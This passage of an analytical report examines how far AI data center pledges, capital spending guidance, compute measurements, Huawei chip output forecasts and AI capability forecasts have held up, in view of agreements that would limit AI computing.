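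The evidence since April mostly points to more building. In November, Texas permitted a 2,582-megawatt gas plant for the Shackelford County campus, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* by Cleanview, which tracks data center projects. The previous permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Cleanview described construction there as well underway in October. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), updated in September, still listed the Doña Ana County site as under construction and projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028, up from 4.6 million in April.

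The Ohio lease covers a much larger site than any of these. OpenAI says it includes about 8 gigawatts of IT power, close to the original Stargate pledge. Only the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and construction will run until 2032. The rest depends on new power plants and transmission lines, permits, environmental reviews and financing. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development* relays a New York Times report that the campus could cost as much as $500 billion, the same as the price of Stargate in January 2025. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Stargate, so it is unclear whether Ohio counts towards the 10 gigawatts. If it does, the partners could claim to have secured 10 gigawatts while abandoning several of the older sites.

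Press reports can make planned capacity look as if it already exists. The headline of Deutscher (2026) is *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, but the article explains that the 10 gigawatts refer to new energy infrastructure and that the first computing capacity will come online in 2028. An analyst who compiled a country's capacity from headlines would enter 10 gigawatts for August 2026, when the site had no operating capacity.

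Stargate's four years run until January 2029, and Epoch judged in April that the partners still had time to finish, so the project hasn't failed yet. So far, the $500 billion pledge has produced construction at most of the named sites, mostly later than the partners said and not always in the places they named.

### The British pledges

In 2025 the British government promoted Nscale's plan to invest $2.5 billion in UK data centers over three years. The plan included a data center in Loughton, which the government presented as the country's largest sovereign AI data center. Computer Weekly wrote that Nscale had announced its "intention to invest" the $2.5 billion.

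In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into pledges by Nscale and CoreWeave. According to the trade publication Capacity, the investigation argued that the industry was "riddled" with "phantom investments", that some of the facilities might not be new investment, and that the promised jobs were unaccounted for. No contract obliged Nscale to spend its pledged £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), and the government said it doesn't audit such pledges. An official announcement of private investment was therefore evidence that a company had made a promise, but not that the company could keep it.

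Loughton is the best-documented case. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) reports that the site was still a scaffolding yard in March. At that time, Computer Weekly gave the opening date as the last quarter of 2026, but later reports put it in the second quarter of 2027. According to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*, Nscale said it had changed the schedule to install Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and expected to start construction between April and June. The town council objected that the building was now 50% taller than in the original design, and asked for proof that it wouldn't strain the local grid.

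In October, Microsoft, the only customer to have signed up, reportedly withdrew over the power supply. ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* says the local network operator is believed to have told Nscale that it couldn't supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft replied that the decision concerned a single site and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. Nscale said it was still committed to Loughton and was exploring other sources of power, and that a "London-wide grid issue" had caused delays. Within about seven months, the expected opening had slipped from late 2026 to perhaps a decade after the original pledge.

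None of this proves that Nscale misled anyone. But a government that had asked to see Nscale's correspondence with the network operator before promoting the project could have learned about the power supply much earlier.

Another British project now has firmer funding. DataVita, a Scottish developer that CoreWeave chose as a partner in 2025, has raised about £300 million of debt for two data centers in Lanarkshire, as Telecompaper's *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres* reported in August. The state's National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of the loan, which gave lenders such as ING and Santander considerably less reason to study the plans before committing their money. Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) again promised more than 3,400 jobs across the zone, but the loan is little evidence that those jobs will be created.

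Loughton is one of many projects waiting for power. TechRadar, citing the energy regulator Ofgem, reports that 315 data centers were queuing for 73 gigawatts of grid connections in June 2026. The government thinks Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030. The queue includes data centers that don't do AI, but the gap is too large for all the applications to be serious, and Ofgem has complained that many are speculative. Ofgem proposes to charge data centers between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. At Loughton's full size of 90 megawatts, that would have cost Nscale between £21 million and £64 million. In October the government also offered priority for grid connections to "strategic" data centers that, among other things, make credible commitments for the power they request, although Legal 500 notes that the government hasn't yet defined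 "strategic".

### Why a young list looks unfinished

GlobalData, a company that sells construction data, counted 583 data center projects announced in 2025. When MEED published the figures in June 2026, 526 of them, or 90 percent, had not reached execution. GlobalData rated the likelihood of proceeding as high for 31 of the 526, medium for 387 and low for 108.

The 90 percent figure is very weak evidence of broken promises, because the projects on the list were between about six and seventeen months old. The same article estimates that an AI data center typically takes two to three years, or longer, to permit, power and build.

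Rapid growth in announcements lowers the share of listed projects that have started construction, even if every project goes ahead on schedule. Suppose companies announce 100 projects in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 600 in 2025, and each starts construction exactly two years after its announcement. At the end of 2025, only the 100 projects from 2023 have started, which is 10 percent of the list.

To find out how many pledges companies keep, an analyst has to follow one year's projects until they have had time to finish. GlobalData's figures for older projects are more useful for this, and show that 149 projects announced in 2023 and 387 announced in 2024 had not begun construction by mid-2026. The 149 are worrying because they have had at least two and a half years to start. But MEED doesn't give the total number of projects announced in 2023, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its article.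 The figure 387 also appears twice, for projects from 2024 and for medium-likelihood projects from 2025, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

The count also gives a small extension the same weight as a gigawatt campus. The value of announced projects rose from $304.4 billion in 2023 to $1.4 trillion in 2025, so how much of the money turns into buildings could depend on a few very large projects.

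### Guidance that was too low

The largest cloud companies have erred in the opposite direction. In 2025 they spent more than their guidance:

| Company | Guidance in early 2025 | Spending in 2025 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | 11% above the top of the range |
| Alphabet | About $75 billion | $91 billion | 22% |
| Amazon | About $100 billion | About $130 billion | About 30% |

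The companies raised their guidance during 2025. The final ranges, given in October, were $70–72 billion for Meta and $91–93 billion for Alphabet, both close to what the companies went on to spend. Microsoft's forecast is harder to check because its financial year ends in June. It planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the year to June 2025, and its capital spending that year was about $88 billion, but that total includes spending on other things. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting firm RSM, told Axios that the companies' spending plans had exceeded expectations for 2025 "by an unusual order of magnitude".

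The pattern has continued in 2026. In February, Axios reported Bloomberg's calculation that the four companies planned to spend about $650 billion. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the total at $725 billion, using figures compiled by the Financial Times. Part of the increase may come from differences in how Bloomberg and the Financial Times compiled their totals, but Amazon also raised its plan from about $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its range from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion. The companies will publish their final figures for the year in early 2027.

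Published totals differ even for spending that has already happened. For the four companies in 2025, Bloomberg's total was $359 billion and the Financial Times' was $410 billion. Companies and analysts define capital spending differently, and some include equipment obtained through finance leases, which work like buying on credit. Microsoft paid about $65 billion in cash for property and equipment in its financial year to June 2025, while its capital spending including finance leases was about $118 billion in calendar year 2025. The choice between these two figures could explain the whole gap, since they differ by $53 billion and the published totals differ by $51 billion. This doesn't confirm which figure either compiler used.

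The choice also affects growth rates. Planned spending for 2026 is 81 percent above 2025 using Bloomberg's figures for both years, and 77 percent above using the Financial Times'. A negotiator who mixed the two sources and compared the $725 billion with the $359 billion would conclude that spending was doubling. The parties to an agreement limiting spending growth would have to settle on a definition of spending before negotiating the percentage.

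Companies sometimes spend less than they forecast. In October 2022, Meta expected to spend $34–39 billion in 2023. It lowered the range several times as it reduced costs, and spent about $28 billion, 23 percent less than the middle of the original range. The 2025 guidance was therefore probably too low because demand kept exceeding companies' expectations during a boom, and guidance could turn out too high if the boom ended.

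Companies also give guidance in dollars, so when the price of memory or chips rises, a company can exceed its guidance without adding more computing than it planned.

### Which pledges have held up

The most reliable projections have been spending guidance for the coming year from companies that pay largely out of their own income. These companies have often already placed the orders when they give the figure, but actual spending has still come in 10 to 30 percent above or below it. An agreement would usually need projections for three years ahead, and this guidance is of little use for those.

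Pledges for named sites where construction has begun come next. Most of the Stargate sites are under construction, but several are late, and another company took over one expansion. These pledges are better evidence that capacity will exist in a country than that a particular company will have it by a particular date. A tenant whose lease payments start only when the buildings are finished, as in Ohio, has little to lose before then.

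National totals based on an intention to invest have the weakest record. Loughton is an example, though one site can't show how often such plans fail. A pledge backed by a letter of intent, or worded as "up to" an amount, belongs in the same group until someone signs a contract with a minimum amount.

A company can move its pledge up this order by making cancellation expensive for itself. In November 2026, two days after Democrats won Congress on a campaign that included curbs on data centers, OpenAI promised to protect other electricity users if its projects were cancelled or delayed. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that OpenAI will provide "financial assurances" and publish annual updates once construction is underway. If the assurances are large, a utility will be able to judge how serious OpenAI is about a site by how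 much money OpenAI puts at risk there.

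## Computing capacity: units, chip production forecasts and completion dates

Companies pledge dollars or gigawatts, but most proposals to limit AI concern computing power. Computing power can be measured in several units, which give very different totals for the same machines.

### One set of chips, several totals

Chips calculate faster when they store each number less precisely. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The owner of 81,000 H100s could therefore accurately report a capacity of 5.4, 80 or 160 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations).

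Counting in H100-equivalents removes most of this ambiguity if everyone converts using the same number format. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds. But the count leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and the H20 shows this even more clearly than the H200. Nvidia designed the H20, which it sold in China until April 2025, with little arithmetic speed and a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s sold there as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models for users. A country with a limit in H100-equivalents would therefore have a reason to buy chips like the H20.

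Power figures vary less, but still enough to matter. Epoch AI puts the capacity of 99 data centers at 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of facility capacity, which would be about 12 to 16 gigawatts.

Chip companies have sold more computing capacity than anyone can locate. According to Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*, the sites in its database were running 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, while chip companies had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025. Most of the remaining capacity was probably in data centers that Epoch hadn't mapped, and some may have been in transit or awaiting installation. By September the database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 26 percent in March, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Orders are less certain than sales. ChinaTalk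 left pending Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 out of its count because nobody had confirmed them.

### A gigawatt in Inner Mongolia and a gigawatt in Texas

The amount of computing that a megawatt supports depends on the chips. Epoch's estimates for three sites show how much:

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia (operating, November 2026) | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | About 480 |
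| Vantage TX1, San Antonio (operating, June 2026) | Nvidia B200 | 39,000 | 32 MW | About 1,220 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas (planned for late 2028) | Nvidia R200 and R300 | 3.62 million | 1,400 MW | About 2,590 |

The figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), *Vantage TX1* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). The Shackelford row describes a plan, and much of its advantage comes from chips that will be newer than those now running in Inner Mongolia. Epoch's projection implies about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the first five buildings and about 3,000 in the last five, presumably because the last five will get the later chip. If all ten buildings got it, the same 1.4 gigawatts would support 4.2 million H100-equivalents.

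If an agreement allowed two countries 5 gigawatts of IT power each, one could run 2.4 million H100-equivalents with the chips at Horinger, while the other could run 12.9 million with the chips planned for Shackelford. The country with the more efficient chips should therefore prefer a limit in gigawatts, and the other a limit in computing power.

The choice of unit can change which data center ranks as the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first with 1,037 megawatts of IT power and Colossus 2 in Tennessee second with 946. Epoch ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity.

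According to Epoch, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continued for two years, the computing record would grow elevenfold and the power record fivefold. A fixed limit in gigawatts would therefore allow about twice as much computing after two years as it did at the start.

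But newer chips don't always do more arithmetic per megawatt. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts in 2028, or about 400 per megawatt, down from 480 today. The last building in that projection, which Epoch expects to open in February 2028, will reportedly use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The version Epoch assumes does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but has comparable memory bandwidth, so the building's capacity would be much higher if measured by bandwidth.

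Epoch says its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Horinger, that would mean roughly 120 to 240 megawatts. The estimates for Horinger and Shackelford differ by a factor of more than five, which is too much for an error of that size to explain.

### China's target and China's total

China's government publishes a national figure for computing power, which depends on the number format used to measure it. Its program to build data centers in western regions aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaFLOP per second in 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study from an Estonian security institute, reports that capacity had reached 268 exaFLOP per second by September 2024 and judges that China was on track.

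The target of 300 exaFLOP per second equals about 4.5 million H100s in 32-bit arithmetic, 300,000 in 16-bit and 150,000 in 8-bit, so a reader who doesn't know the format could easily misread it. Even the 32-bit conversion is misleading, because the official total covers the country's data centers generally, including ordinary servers that would be little use for training large models.

The regional figures seem to mix formats. Hanso's table gives 2024 capacity for places in seven of the program's eight regional hubs, which add up to 278 exaFLOP per second. This total exceeds the whole country's capacity in September, even though it leaves out the Yangtze River Delta, one of China's richest regions. Some of the regional figures date from the end of the year, which may explain part of the excess, but Ningxia's 31 exaFLOP per second is explicitly in 16-bit arithmetic. If that capacity came from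 H100s, it would be only about 2 exaFLOP per second in the format used for the national figure.

Local targets deserve more suspicion than the national one. The target for the Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia is 800 exaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic by 2027. Hanso thought this seemed unfeasible, though local government documents support the figure. Meeting the target would take about 810,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's estimate of Huawei's total production in 2026.

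A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a newer, much larger national figure from a speech on the National Data Administration's website, 1,590 exaFLOP per second of AI computing power by the end of 2025. That is more than five times the 2025 target, but it doesn't show that China beat the target fivefold, because the comment doesn't give a number format and the figure covers only AI computing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the figure would correspond to about 24 million H100s, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by then, but in 16-bit arithmetic to about 1.6 million, which is plausible.

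ChinaTalk's own count, made from sales records, company filings and simulations, lets us check this:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents (median) |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled in | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Abroad, used by Chinese companies through the cloud | 1,026,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

The chips in China come to about 1.8 million, close to the 1.6 million that the official figure would imply in 16-bit arithmetic. This is encouraging, but nobody outside the government knows whether the official figure includes smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its own total. The estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count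 chips abroad in China's total. A limit on computing within a country's borders would exclude them, and they make up more than a third of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can use.

China's official total of 1,590 exaFLOP per second is more than 5,000 times what its machines add up to on recent editions of the TOP500, the best-known public list of supercomputers. Those machines total roughly 0.3 exaFLOP per second. The gap doesn't show whether the official figure is honest, because the two totals measure different things. The official total adds up rated speeds across whole data centers. The TOP500 measures how fast each machine solves one standard problem in 64-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is at least fifteen times slower than in 16-bit. It lists only individual machines whose owners choose to enter them, and Chinese owners have largely stopped entering new ones.

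A projection of China's rank has similar problems. Hanso cites a government department in Shaanxi province, which said that the US had 31 percent of the world's computing power in 2021 and China 27 percent, and that China was estimated to overtake the US by 2025. By ChinaTalk's count, China has access to about 14 percent of the world's AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Both sources could be right, since the first covers all computing and the second covers only AI chips, which is the measure an agreement about AI would need.

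Installed capacity can also sit idle. Hanso cites Chinese telecommunications analysts who found that companies were using only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in three western clusters. The analysts blamed overbuilding, expensive data lines and incompatible equipment. Some western centers mostly store data.

### Forecasts of Huawei's output

China's future computing capacity depends heavily on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, because American export controls restrict which chips China can buy abroad. The controls also restrict the tools and memory Huawei needs to make its own. Forecasts of Huawei's output have been part of the debate over the controls. If Huawei can replace Nvidia, the controls cost American companies sales and achieve little, but otherwise they are keeping China short of computing power.

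In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The figure suggested that the controls were holding Huawei back, though Kessler warned lawmakers against a false sense of security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was saying that China was "right behind us". Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in Chinese sales, so Huang had a reason to make its rival look strong. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) answered him with production figures, including a reported Huawei target of 400,000 chips for 2025, which they thought the company might miss.

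Some of the other figures measured different things. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2025. It expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because there wasn't enough high-bandwidth memory. Quoting the die estimate as a number of chips would overstate the forecast at least fivefold.

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a real competitor. He wanted to keep the controls, and he tried to show that his case held even if Huawei did much better than expected. His median case followed the highest public estimates, and his aggressive case doubled them. Epoch AI later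 published estimates of its own in a 2026 report on Huawei's chip roadmap:

| Forecast or estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | | |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 (finished chips) | 200,000–300,000 | | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

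If Epoch's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips is right, the US official estimate was too low by a factor of four. McGuire's median case was too low by half, and his aggressive case, which he presented as more than most analysts expected, was about right for 2025. The US government, which has an interest in the controls, would then have published a figure that understated a rival's output. That doesn't show that the department misstated anything on purpose, and nobody has published an audited count of Huawei's chips.

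Forecasters probably made the error because they looked at what China could make under the controls and underestimated what it had bought beforehand. According to Epoch, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before controls on it took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, showed dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea.

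McGuire's main conclusion held despite the error. In his aggressive case, Huawei would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, a share of under 4 percent. At the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6 percent. Chip counts understate the gap because Huawei's chips are much weaker, which McGuire had allowed for.

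The comparison also matters for the H200 decision. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s, or 3 million H100-equivalents, would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output. But this was a scenario, and the orders were still in what ChinaTalk called "regulatory limbo" when it made its count.

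Epoch's forecasts for later years start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory. They use SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 5,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025, rising to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, adds the output of a smaller supplier, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. It then calculates how many chips the memory can supply and converts that number into H100-equivalents.

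Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. That is roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output, or 3.2 percent measured by memory bandwidth. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get in China, an amount Epoch considers implausibly large, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. For 2030, an optimistic calculation gives 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

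The 2026 figure depends more on Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory than these later ones do. Epoch expects about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the stockpile to run out during the year. It expects another 750,000 to use slower memory that isn't affected by the same shortage. Output in 2027 will therefore be a better test of the controls than output in 2025 was. If Huawei's output keeps growing after the stockpile runs out, either Chinese memory production has grown faster than Epoch assumed or Huawei has found another supply.

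Huawei's published roadmap includes some unflattering details. McGuire noticed that the chips planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C and read this as a sign that Huawei's domestic manufacturer was struggling. Epoch suggests, more specifically, that Huawei chose smaller dies because more of them come out without defects. Detailed specifications give outsiders something to check, even when a company's overall message is optimistic.

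### Will the buildings open on time?

A chip adds to a country's capacity only when it has a powered building to run in. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that almost 40 percent of the US data center projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. Its evidence came from SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite. Delfineo (2026), which summarized the story, added SynMax's estimate that construction hadn't begun on more than 60 percent of the projects due in 2027. It listed shortages of electricians and pipefitters, turbines and transformers among the causes.

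In Shackelford County, the most prominent example, images from early April showed six cleared plots and construction on only one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax thought that building might be finished by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic.

The companies denied any delays. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its build-out "is on schedule", Oracle said that each data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same of its site in Milam County. None of these statements, as quoted, included a date. A developer can keep a project on schedule by changing the schedule, and SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* criticizes companies for doing this quietly.

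Part of the apparent delay at Shackelford came from the reporting. Tom's Hardware wrote that the entire 1.4-gigawatt project was due in the second half of 2026, but Converge Digest's *Vantage Data Centers Commits $25B to 1.4GW Campus in Texas* shows that Vantage, the developer, had promised only the first building by then. Even the first building looks late. State filings put its completion in February 2027, and Epoch estimates August 2027 after adding six months to install and test the equipment. Epoch expects the last building in November 2028.

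SynMax sells forecasts of delays, so it has a commercial interest in them. Its post about the Financial Times story invited readers to request a product demonstration, and it described the 40 percent as a share of "energy projects" when the newspaper's figure was about data centers. The sales pitch doesn't make the satellite images wrong, but it is a reason to look for an independent test of the forecasts.

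Other trackers disagreed about the scale of the delays. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that in February the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects with 16 gigawatts due in 2026 and estimated that 30 to 50 percent would be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. That capacity could still have opened in 2026 only if developers built it in much less than the usual 12 to 18 months.

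The claim soon circulated as "half of US capacity delayed or canceled". SemiAnalysis attacked it in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), arguing that Sightline's list consisted largely of publicly announced megaprojects, many from inexperienced developers who never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of the year had changed in six months by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent. SemiAnalysis also sells data and has an interest in appearing steadier than its competitors. Its argument was aimed at Sightline and doesn't refute SynMax.

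Knuhtsen and colleagues also described delays. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 megawatts by the end of that year. By mid-December, about 25 were running, although the building had gone up faster than most. At the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, Oracle was promising delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expected no power there before 2029, because a gas pipeline lacked approval. In November, Epoch still projected that the site would be complete in 2028. Two careful trackers can therefore differ by more than a year on when the same site will be ready.

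The best evidence on outcomes so far is SynMax's check of its own forecasts, *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* It starts from a list, dated September 8, 2025, of 168 projects totaling 11 gigawatts that developers or industry sources expected to open by June 30, 2026. Of that capacity, 5.5 gigawatts opened on time. SynMax thought the reported dates for 12 projects were too early to be physically possible, and 11 of those projects were late. Because SynMax sells the method, it would be useful to have the same test from an independent source.

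But the forecast of total capacity was much more accurate than the list of projects. The market added about 10 gigawatts in that period, against the 11 expected, because projects that weren't on the September list made up for the late ones. (SynMax puts the unlisted projects at 5.3 gigawatts, which would make the total nearer 10.8.) A negotiator using the list would have been badly wrong about which companies would have capacity in June 2026, but only about 10 percent too high on how much the market would add. The match was partly luck, since unlisted projects won't necessarily replace delayed ones. SynMax has published only one such test.

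The 40 percent figure can't be checked until spring 2027, because a project due in December won't be three months late until March. By November 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were each running at close to a gigawatt, and Abilene had 824 megawatts of IT power. Including cooling and other losses, the whole Abilene site comes to roughly 1.0 to 1.15 gigawatts, most of the 1.2 gigawatts the partners had planned. Delfineo's summary of the April story had named Abilene as the only project on track.

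## Capability forecasts: how they have turned out

Forecasts of AI abilities are harder to check than forecasts of when a data center will open, which satellite images can confirm. Anyone who forecasts that AI will be able to do a programmer's job also has to explain how others will recognize that ability. Outsiders can score a forecast if it specifies a quantity, a threshold, a date, a probability and who will judge the result.

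Most public forecasts lack a date, a probability or a clear way to judge the outcome. In 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". That has a date and a rough probability, but "smarter" could refer to chess or to running a company. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of old forecasts with verdicts, rates it mostly false and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The list also includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics. McLau's forecast had all three, since a mathematics institute decides who has earned the prize, but it didn't come true.

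One wrong forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's reliability. Forecasts made with 60 percent confidence should be wrong four times in ten, and it takes many of them to check whether they are.

### The time horizon

Many capability forecasts now predict the time horizon of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests these models, gives them a large set of tasks, mostly software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model completes nearly all the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take 12 hours and few of those that take a week, its time horizon is 12 hours. The model may need much less than 12 hours to do the tasks that take a person that long.

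A stricter version requires 80 percent success. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success. At 80 percent it was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A forecast that AI will "do 16-hour tasks" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the success rate, because the two estimates differ by a factor of at least five.

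Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the time horizon measured by METR used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Forecasters like such a trend because it is easy to extrapolate. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds, using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to gain. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

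METR also changes its tasks, and on November 20, 2026, it published results from a new set that includes much longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. One new task asked models to design tests that METR's researchers might use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who scores a 2025 forecast now has to choose between the tasks its author knew and the ones METR uses today. Even on the same tasks, the test settings can change a model's score.

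### Amodei's 90 percent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known short-range forecast by an AI company in Washington on March 10, 2025. He said he thought the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Nobody can score the second forecast, because "may" is compatible with any outcome.

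The first has a quantity, a threshold and a date. But Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as code, and the verdict depends on both:

| Which code | Share written by AI | 90 percent by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly |
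| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025, on a minority of teams | Probably |
| Code outside the AI labs | About 30% at Microsoft in April 2025; 29% of American Python functions on GitHub, in a study from January 2026 | No |

The October estimates come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Anthropic published the May figure, and Fortune (2026) reported the figures from outside the labs. Fortune also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who put the company-wide share at 70 to 90 percent in January 2026.

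Seven months after the forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Newspapers reported the first answer. Redwood Research judged the forecast false and expected Anthropic to need 9 to 15 months, not the 3 to 6 Amodei had forecast. It estimated that its own forecast would have put rather more than twice as much probability on what happened as Amodei's did (a little over one bit better).

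In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the subject with Amodei in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei answered that it had happened "at least at some places", and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that 90 percent of software engineers would no longer be needed. He called the share of lines a "very weak criterion". He said that AI doing 90 percent of an engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos, is much further along, and that a 90 percent fall in demand for engineers is further still.

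The 2025 transcript supports him on the engineers but offers him little support on scope, because he narrowed "the code" to "at least at some places" only after the deadline. Anthropic later did better by publishing the share of merged code, the less flattering figure, and explaining in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more had included scripts and experimental code.

### OpenAI's research intern

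In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI met this goal on schedule by its own measure. On September 6, 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

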